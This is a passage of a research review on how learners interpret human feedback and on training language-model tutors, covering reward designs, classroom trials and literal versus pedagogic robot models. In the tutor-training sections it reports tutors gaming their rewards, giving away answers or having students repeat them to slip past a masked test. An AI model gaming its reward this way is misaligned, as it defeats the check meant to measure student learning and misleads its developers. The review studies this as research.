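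Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of the rounds. They gave descriptions, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued", in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in only 6%. They began with descriptions and moved towards praise and criticism as the learners improved. This trend reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level, so the teachers were probably reacting to performance rather than following a fixed schedule.

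This shift is a mild form of withdrawing support, and it makes a reward learner's job harder. If a teacher has stopped mentioning pink squares by the eighth level, pink squares may no longer matter, or the learner may already be collecting them.

Sumers and colleagues built three programs to take the learner's place. The *literal* program takes each remark at face value. The *pragmatic* program also assumes that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is a recommendation and that features the teacher doesn't mention are not worth collecting. The third is a neural network trained on the recorded games to predict the weights directly. All three treat each message as separate evidence.

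The researchers tested the programs on messages from the recorded games and then with 148 new people teaching live. The scores are average percentages of the highest possible score over ten levels.

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human learner | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program did nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores. Programs also improved faster from level to level with live teachers, who could respond to what the program had just done.

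But the pragmatic program's second assumption is wrong when a teacher moves on to a new lesson. Suppose the learner has mastered pink squares and the teacher writes, "Yellow is bad." The program lowers its estimate for pink squares because the teacher did not mention them. This probably does limited damage in this game, because later praise applies to everything the robot has just collected and so raises the estimate again. Descriptions still helped the program most. It scored 58.2 on a separate set of levels when it learned only from descriptions, drawn from many different teachers, and 50.4 when it learned only from praise and criticism.

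Teachers in the game had little reason to withhold information. Their bonus rose with the learner's score, and they could raise all the later scores by describing the valuable objects truthfully at the start. So although the programs handled feedback that changed over time, they never had to interpret feedback from a teacher who was deliberately withholding the answer.

### Scoring one reply at a time

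In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) give each of a tutor's possible replies a score:

score = λ × P(next answer is right) + (1 − λ) × quality

One language model predicts whether the student will answer correctly. Another, GPT-4o, rates the reply against a list of teaching principles, which include not giving the final answer. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer replies that scored higher by at least 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o, and 45% for human tutors. The trained tutor's quality rating was about the same as GPT-4o's.

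One example shows where the improvement came from. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student calculating her profit has forgotten to subtract what she paid. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, which gave a predicted 33% chance of a right answer. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total profit, which raised the predicted chance to 59%. The trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2, which raised it to 84%.

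GPT-4o's reply and the trained tutor's reply both got full marks for quality, so the difference between their scores, 0.795 and 0.92, comes entirely from the trained tutor's easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues consider this a strength, because the trained tutor breaks a problem into manageable tasks that usually require more than simple arithmetic. But a question can also be easy because the tutor has already decided what to calculate, which may be what the student needs to practise. The prediction of the student's next answer doesn't show which of these reasons makes the question easy.

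A rating of a single reply can take later effects into account. When a rater gives credit for withholding the answer, the rating includes a guess about those effects, much as a preference based on regret does. This works only for moves whose later value the rater can foresee. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and, on average, ranked the trained tutor's highest for the chance that the learner would answer correctly next, but their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06). If people find it this hard to predict a learner's next answer, they are unlikely to be much better at predicting the learner's answers a week later.

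Rating schemes also differ in what a tutor is supposed to withhold. *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) marks replies to students' handwritten work on six criteria. One is staying within the current step instead of giving away the rest of the solution, but three others are identifying the key idea, proposing the right operation and carrying it out. A tutor who asks the student to find the next step could therefore lose half the marks.

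### Testing the student after the dialogue

A designer can instead wait until the conversation ends and test the student. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this with a method now known as TutorRL. A 7-billion-parameter tutor discussed a mathematics problem with a simulated student, played by another language model. The student then tried the same problem again several times with the whole conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was

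reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

The judges, also language models, rejected dialogues in which the tutor gave away the answer or was otherwise unhelpful. Under this formula, giving away the answer earns the tutor a higher reward whenever it increases the share solved by more than λ. A tutor trained with no penalty soon learned to give away answers.

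| Penalty λ | Improvement in the student's solve rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

At a penalty of 1 or more, a rejected dialogue can't earn more than an accepted one, because the share solved can't exceed 1. The tutor still gave away some solutions, possibly because the training judges missed them. A different model counted them in the final test.

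Macina and colleagues argue that the test is flawed because the student can pass it by copying the tutor's words. Their method, EDUARDO, changes the test in two ways.

First, the student is tested on an **unseen problem**. For each of 8,671 training problems, a language model wrote a variant that needs the same method but has a different answer. If the tutor helps the student add up the prime factors of 85,085, the student might be tested on the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. Before any tutoring, the student attempts the variant 16 times, which shows how often it succeeds without help.

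Second, the researchers **mask the tutor's words**. When the dialogue ends, they replace each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leave the student's messages in place. The student then makes another 16 attempts at the variant without the tutor's explanations, except for what the student wrote down.

The gain compares the success rates before and after:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

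If the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 7 of 16 after it, the gain is 0.1875 / 0.75 = 0.25. When the success rate falls, the gain is the difference between the two rates, undivided.

The dialogue must also meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which a language model judges by majority vote. The tutor must make no factual errors and must not hand over the solution. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as handing over the solution, even if the tutor phrases it as a question.

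| Outcome of the dialogue | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meets both conditions, and the student improves | gain × brevity factor |
| Meets both conditions, but the student doesn't improve | gain |
| Fails either condition | −0.2 |

The brevity factor is 1 if a tutor stays within its length limits, and it falls as messages or private reasoning exceed them. If every message is twice the permitted length, the factor is at most one half.

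The condition on factual errors also limits how long the tutor can leave a mistake uncorrected. The tutor may wait for the student to notice, but it fails if an error remains at the end and it has neither pointed the error out nor led the student to correct it. A teacher who ends a lesson with a mistake unaddressed, planning to return to it the next day, would fail.

### Why the new test did not stop the tutor from telling

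Macina and colleagues expected that, with the unseen problem and the masking, the tutor would gain nothing by giving answers. To measure what each part of the method contributed, they trained versions of their smallest tutor (4 billion parameters), each with one part removed. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's reply at the same point in a dialogue.

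| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the unseen problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues and the student's gain was about the same. Giving away the solution neither helped nor hurt any longer, so training didn't discourage it. The mask also fails to hide the tutor's words when the student copies them. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which the researchers now count as a failure of the first condition.

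The 13% in the last row is misleading. That tutor often used up its limit on private reasoning, so 27% of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Each version was also run only once and at one size. The difference between 31% and 61% is large, but the comparison doesn't show that every part of the method is necessary.

Even the full method didn't always reduce how often tutors gave away the solution. The largest tutor did so in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. TutorRL's tutor did so in 83% of dialogues in this test, far more than in its own paper, but the two papers used different judges.

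### The disappearance of independent work

The reward isn't defined in terms of any particular teaching move, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show which moves led to higher reward. Macina and colleagues used a language model to sort the largest tutor's messages from before and after training into 13 types.

| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
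| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |

Requests for justification more than doubled. In one dialogue, the untrained model told a student why one sequence was arithmetic and another was not, while the trained tutor asked what the difference was. A score based on the student's next answer gives the tutor no clear reason to ask, because the student was about to choose the right option anyway. Under EDUARDO's test, asking helps because the student's reply stays visible, while a tutor's explanation does not.

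Requests for independent work fell to zero. The researchers explain that the benefit of withdrawing support appears over several problems, while each of their dialogues covers only one. A tutor that sets an exercise for the student to do without help uses up part of the conversation, but the benefit would come after the final test. EDUARDO's horizon is longer than that of a score for a single reply, but it still ends with the dialogue.

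They did not check this explanation by training a tutor over several problems. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) use a longer horizon in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*. Their program divides a topic such as tariffs and sanctions into subtopics that build on each other, then chooses what to teach next for up to 100 turns. It earns 10 points on the turn when the student masters the whole topic and loses 0.1 points on each of the other turns. Teaching a basic subtopic loses points immediately but is worthwhile because the student can't learn the later ones without it. The resulting tutor brought more simulated students to full mastery than leading language models working alone, and in fewer turns.

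That reward credits groundwork but still doesn't credit withdrawing help. The program learned to choose subtopics by practising on a simulated student, a simple formula in which the chance of a correct answer rises with every exchange on a subtopic. The simulated student never becomes dependent on help, so the program gains nothing by withdrawing it.

### What simulated students leave out

EDUARDO's student has a similar limitation. It is a fixed language model, so only the text it is given changes during a dialogue. Macina and colleagues chose it because it makes real mistakes rather than pretending to be confused, but they acknowledge that it lacks a human learner's working memory and emotions. It can't lose confidence after a long struggle or forget the method by next week. Their simulated gain also distinguishes poorly between tutors. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and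 93% of dialogues still achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the best tutor reached only 0.29.

For that reason, the researchers base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks, some of which score single replies. So part of the evidence that a tutor trained on a later result teaches well comes from judging one turn at a time.

Findings from simulated students may not hold for real ones. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) examined which tutoring moves were associated with success in two collections of mathematics conversations. Telling the student things was associated with failure when a language model played the student, but giving instructions and explanations was associated with success on a forum with real students. These are correlations, and a tutor may tell a student more because the student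 is already failing. Success on the forum also meant that the replies resolved the original question, a measure that favours explanations and doesn't show whether the student could solve the next problem alone.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Only 9 estimated the student's knowledge, used the estimate to choose an action, followed an explicit teaching policy and measured a later outcome. Ten measured learning in people, and one of these tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had narrower aims, such as building a better simulated student, so the counts aren't a failure rate. But they do mean that most claims about moves with a delayed benefit rest on ratings or simulations.

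### Trials with human learners

Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, describes the largest classroom trial in this section. Researchers divided nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface that gave answers. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and mostly gave hints instead of direct answers. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

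*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper, reports that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than those who had never had it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm.

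Hints therefore led to better unaided work than direct answers did, but this doesn't show that they taught students more than practice without AI. The cause is also uncertain, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in its input from teachers as well as in what it withheld. The students who got hints also did better during practice, so hints didn't look like a sacrifice at the time.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in which easy answers had a similar drawback. Some participants were given an assistant that already had the solution to each problem, then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant for fractions solved 57% of the last three problems, while the control group solved 74% and skipped fewer. However, the researchers had excluded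 people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without help. The difference shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still significant. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. Afterwards, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

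| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, but no better than people who had no assistant. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning. The assistant never refused to give an answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tutor withholds one from someone who wants it.

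Withholding help altogether can also fail. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not significant. A student who doesn't know where to start may learn little from struggling alone, as the assistance dilemma would predict.

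To isolate the effect of withholding answers, researchers need to vary only whether the tutor withholds them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms that compares pre-written hints with live chat, so it tests two ways of guiding students rather than guidance against giving answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a closer test, which has not yet been run. One group of students would have no tutor, another would have a tutor that must withhold answers, and a third would have a tutor that an instructor can allow to explain. All three groups would take a test without the tutor two weeks after the unit.

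Researchers have also found a delayed benefit from a different teaching decision, choosing what to practise next. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial in which an AI tutor adjusted the difficulty of exercises to each student in one group. That group did better on an unaided final exam than students who worked through the exercises in a fixed order.

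## The opposite mistake: reading a plan into feedback that has none

A tutor who asks a question instead of explaining a method may have planned the lesson that way, or may have forgotten the method. An observer who always assumes a plan will misread the tutor who forgot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that a similar mistake, assuming that people are teaching when they aren't, does more harm than failing to recognize when they are.

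### Literal and pedagogic people and robots

A *literal human* pursues the goal directly, and a *literal robot* assumes that people do this. A *pedagogic human* chooses actions for what they will teach a literal robot, and a *pedagogic robot* assumes it is watching a pedagogic human.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may cross the grass. It watches one person walk past. If crossing the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

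Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot reasons that the person was certain to do this if the grass is off limits and had a 50% chance of doing it if the grass is fine, so its belief that the grass is off limits rises to 67%. A pedagogic robot becomes completely sure, because it assumes that a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false.

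We can compare the four pairings by squared error, (1 − the probability the robot gives to the truth)². The averages below assume that the grass is fine half the time.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.056 | 0 |
| Literal human | 0.167 | 0.25 |

### The ranking in three steps

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones:

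U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot can't do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.

The second and fourth terms are the two mismatches, so a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

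The shared payoff can be the reward from the task or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The robot has to respond as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes it is working with. The human only has to do at least as well as literal behaviour would when working with a literal robot. A clumsy teacher meets this condition, but if the teacher's lessons confuse the robot, the condition is not met and the second step fails.

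The ranking compares mismatches that involve different people, but a designer can choose only the robot, not the people it works with. In the grass example, the literal robot has the lower average error if fewer than 60% of people are teaching, and the pedagogic robot does if more than 60% are. The theorem alone doesn't determine which robot to build, because that depends on how many people teach and how bad each mismatch is.

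### Demonstrations from 60 people

To see how real people fit these categories, Milli and Dragan reused data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved through coloured grids to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid, and their bonus also included the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over the same safe tiles.

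The two robots used models of behaviour from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. In the pedagogic model, a person values each step by

points + κ × (increase in a literal robot's belief in the true goal)

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. After each demonstration, the robot named the goal it considered most probable.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with teachers. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, which contradicts the first inequality. That difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that the literal robot is better for teachers, but the experiment found no benefit from the pedagogic robot in the situation it was designed for.

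The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem is how real teachers differ from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some teachers were behaving literally. The literal model better described 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. When they simulated this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

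Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot beat the literal one in simulation, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to departures from the model that they could not identify. The test also covers only one simple task and one pair of models, so another pedagogic model might do better.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, in which a person takes each step pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. With α at 0.5, the model predicted the teachers' steps far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model, but the robot's guesses about the teachers' goals did not improve.

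They show how this can happen with a small example. A learner considers two goals equally likely and sees nine actions. People with goal 1 choose X twice and Y once, and people with goal 2 choose Y twice and Z four times. Two models of these people differ only in their predictions for goal 2.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
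| Goal 2, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times the probability that the second model does. But X and Z reveal the goal under either model, so only the three Ys matter for inference. The first model gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 after each Y, for a joint probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second gives goal 2 a probability of 2/3 after each Y. Goal 2 is the true goal in two of the three cases, so the joint probability of the true goals is 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148.

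The example depends on a second error. The learner starts with even odds, although twice as many of the actions came from people with goal 2. With the correct starting odds, the first model scores 0.148 and the second 0.128, so the second model did better in the example only because its own error offset the error in the starting odds.

Even without that coincidence, a model's predictions can be accurate when its inferences are wrong, and vice versa. One model might get people's walking speed wrong and still infer correctly whether the grass is off limits, because speed has nothing to do with the grass. Another might predict walking speed perfectly but infer wrongly because it misestimates how often people avoid the grass when walking on it is allowed. So a designer choosing between readings of feedback should check how often each one recovers a known goal, as Li and colleagues did with the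 grocery bag, as well as how well it predicts the next push.

### When a literal robot can't be corrected

Seven years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defended the pedagogic robot. In its example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

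A person who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side, but a literal person who wants the tall shape would also do this half the time. If the literal robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, its belief after seeing the block can rise to at most

2b / (1 + b)

however rational it assumes the person to be. With b at 0.2, the limit is 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes the tall shape. Nothing the person does can produce the wide one.

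A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block, because that would leave no doubt about the goal. It therefore takes a side block to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a highly rational person and robot can always understand each other in this way if each goal has its own signal and using that signal has no downside for the person.

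They argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But the same example shows Milli and Dragan's problem. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape. The literal robot always builds the tall one, so it is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is always right with people who use the signals, but only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in calculations, so they don't know how many people would use the signals.

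### Planning around a limit without meaning to teach

Milli and Dragan's argument mostly doesn't affect the sequence reading, because people can plan without wanting to teach. The person with the grocery bag would need the same two pushes even if the robot could learn nothing, so in Milli and Dragan's terms this person is literal. Their literal model already scores each step by its long-run value, so it allows for detours. Li and colleagues likewise score a series by its rewards and effort, not by what the robot will learn.

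The ranking also doesn't apply if a short-sighted person replaces the literal human and a planner replaces the pedagogic one. The second step would require the planner to do at least as well as the short-sighted person with a robot that uses the independent reading, but in the example with two arms and one target, the planner does worse. If the goal is A, which penalises a gap between the arms, that robot's log-odds for A rise by an average of 0.79 per series when the person is short-sighted, but fall by 0.33 when the person plans.

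A learner can still see a plan in physical actions that have none, much as the mushroom listener could assume too long a horizon. Suppose a short-sighted person with goal B, which ignores the gap, pushes arm 1 and then arm 2 because each push immediately scores a point. Reading the pushes independently gives odds for A of 0.637, which correctly favours B, while reading them as a sequence gives 1.488, which wrongly favours A.

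A cautious learner could give each kind of person half the weight:

P(both pushes | A) = (0.179 + 0.384) / 2 = 0.281

P(both pushes | B) = (0.281 + 0.258) / 2 = 0.269

The odds for A are then 1.044 to 1, a probability of 51%. The learner avoids a serious mistake by learning almost nothing from the two pushes.

People don't always finish a series, however, and unfinished series are informative too. The next table gives the average change per series in the log-odds for A, with β at 1. In the long run, the learner moves towards A if the number is positive and towards B if it is negative.

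| Person | Independent reading | Sequence reading | Half weight to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with goal A | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Planner with goal B | −0.52 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Short-sighted, goal A | +0.79 | −0.13 | +0.57 |
| Short-sighted, goal B | −0.65 | −0.28 | −0.35 |

Under the sequence reading, the learner eventually corrects its early mistake about the short-sighted person with goal B, who often leaves one arm behind, but it remains wrong about the short-sighted person with goal A. That person often does nothing at first, then moves a single arm on the last step, and ends up with a gap in 26% of series. A planner with goal A would end up with a gap in only 8%, so the learner infers from the gaps that the person doesn't mind them.

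In this example, missing a real plan misleads the learner faster than imagining one, the reverse of what Milli and Dragan found for teaching. Other rewards could change which mistake misleads faster. With the mixed reading, the learner moves towards the right goal for all four people, but slowly. When the person is a planner with goal A, the learner needs about 53 series on average to reach 95% belief in that goal, compared with about 12 with the sequence reading.

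Nobody has measured how often real people push without a plan when a task calls for one. The grocery bag experiment can't show this, because its instructions encouraged planning.

### Inferring what kind of person is giving the feedback

The mixed reading is slow because it starts each series with the same half-and-half assumption. If a person keeps the same habits, a learner can update its belief about those habits as well as about the goal. Suppose somebody pushes both arms in all ten series. The fixed mixture reaches only 61% for A, but a learner that infers both the habits and the goal reaches 94%, because a planner with goal A is the most likely of the four people to push both arms every time. A short-sighted person with goal B would probably have stopped after one push at least once, since they do so in 21% of series, compared with 4% for the planner with goal A.

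Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated this approach with a robot that sorts screws by length. A person points to one screw that counts as short. Some people choose a short screw at random, while others choose one near the cut-off, the longest length that still counts as short, which gives the robot more information. A robot that inferred both the cut-off and the person's strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed a single strategy. When 90% of the simulated people pointed near the cut-off, a robot that always treated both strategies as equally likely did worse than one that assumed everybody pointed near the cut-off. A robot that started with the same wrong assumption but updated it came to match one that was given each person's strategy.

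Each simulated person used one strategy from the robot's list throughout. Real people may use strategies that aren't on the list and switch between strategies, which could explain why a mixed model didn't help Milli and Dragan's robot.

Some evidence from real users suggests that modelling a planner can help. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) considers systems that ask people about one item at a time, such as whether they liked a film. A naive user answers truthfully. A planning user may say yes to a poor item because the system will then look at better ones nearby, as the music listener did by giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated. The learner treats each answer as a mixture of naive and planning behaviour, and estimates the weight of each from the answers. In simulations and a user study, learning improved when the system had a model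 of the person teaching it.

Any such model needs a good account of how people teach, and researchers are still working on one. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) treats the variation in people's teaching as systematic rather than random, which suggests a robot could learn to recognise it. The paper describes current models of teachers' decisions as limited because they come from theory or from people reacting to a particular robot.

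### Asking

A robot that can't tell whether a push belongs to a plan could ask the person what comes next. Asking whether they meant to push arm 1 wouldn't help, because people with either goal would say yes. Each question interrupts the person, so the robot should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can judge when to infer a missing detail from context and when to ask about it. The models built block structures from the instructions of two speakers, who each left out a colour or a number in 12 of 20 instructions. "Pragmatic Pia" left out only what the builder could infer from context, usually that the new blocks matched the last ones. With "Literal Lisa", the same inference was right in only 4 of the 12 cases. Models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10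 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

A builder who asks and understands the answer therefore always gets 5 points, and guessing is better only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. The best strategy is to ask Lisa every time she leaves something out and never to ask Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
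| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of these models, all from 2025, adapted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 hardly asked anything, while Gemini used about 59 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. But when the models rated their confidence instead of asking questions in a separate test, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, at 0.6 points on a four-point scale. Apparently, a model can be less confident about an unreliable speaker's instructions without adapting its questions much to that speaker.

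People did adapt. The 40 human builders who asked at least one question asked questions in 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, although nobody answered them.

### Waiting

Instead of asking, a robot could wait to learn until the person seems to have finished. That way it doesn't act on the first push before it has seen the second. But waiting doesn't show whether the person had a plan, because treating the pushes as independent and treating them as a sequence still lead to different conclusions after both pushes.

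Long delays also make people worse teachers. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and grouped them by how often the robot updated what it had learned. When a robot learned only after the session, teachers couldn't see its progress while they taught. In one study, teachers in this position gave redundant demonstrations, took longer and reported a higher mental workload than those whose robot learned during the session. The review is preliminary, and several of its conclusions rest on only a few studies.

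Waiting a few seconds for a second push should do much less harm than waiting for the end of a session. But if the robot shows no reaction in that time, the person may repeat the first push.

### Showing teachers what the learner has understood

Milli and Dragan suggest instead keeping the robot simple and helping people to teach it. The second step of their proof implies that a literal robot does no worse when people become better at teaching it.

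*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that shows what it expects the teacher to do next. The teacher sorts objects into three bins, and each time they pick one up, the learner indicates the bin it would choose. In an online test with 87 people, objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and those further away belonged in the bin of the same shape.

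The predictions helped the learner only when it began with a strong bias towards the closest bin. Teachers who could see this bias gave more examples of the other rule. When the learner started without a bias, its predictions gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it had learned but didn't improve its performance. A third learner couldn't represent shape, so it could never learn the second rule. When teachers saw its predictions, they gave more examples and its performance fell, though they understood its limits better.

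A real robot then used its gaze to make the same predictions for 17 people. Only nine understood what the gaze meant, and the robot learned better only from those nine. The others thought it was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. Everyone taught without the gaze first, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

Huang and colleagues' learner reveals its current guess, but the teacher still has to work out which example caused it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, compared what the teacher meant to teach with what the learner picked up. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. For each set, people typed a description of what they meant to teach, in up to ten words, but the robot learned only from the tokens.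 If someone meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens of different colours, the robot learned "small".

One group received feedback on how well the result matched their intention, another learned only whether the robot had picked up anything, and a third received neither kind of feedback. The groups reached 80.9%, 73.4% and 68.3% of the maximum score. The first group's lead over the second is barely significant in a one-sided test and would not be significant in a two-sided one. All three groups were very frustrated, and people in the first group didn't report understanding the robot any better than the others did.

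Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, propose that a learner could also choose its signals according to what the teacher seems to believe about it. They warn that confusing signals can give the teacher false beliefs about what the learner knows or how it learns. Dallas and colleagues describe a stronger version of this problem in studies where robots followed a script and learned nothing. The robots' gaze and apparent responsiveness still convinced people that the robots were learning, so people exaggerated their own movements and changed their timing to help. A system that later learned from recordings of those sessions would find signs of teaching that people had directed at robots that weren't learning.
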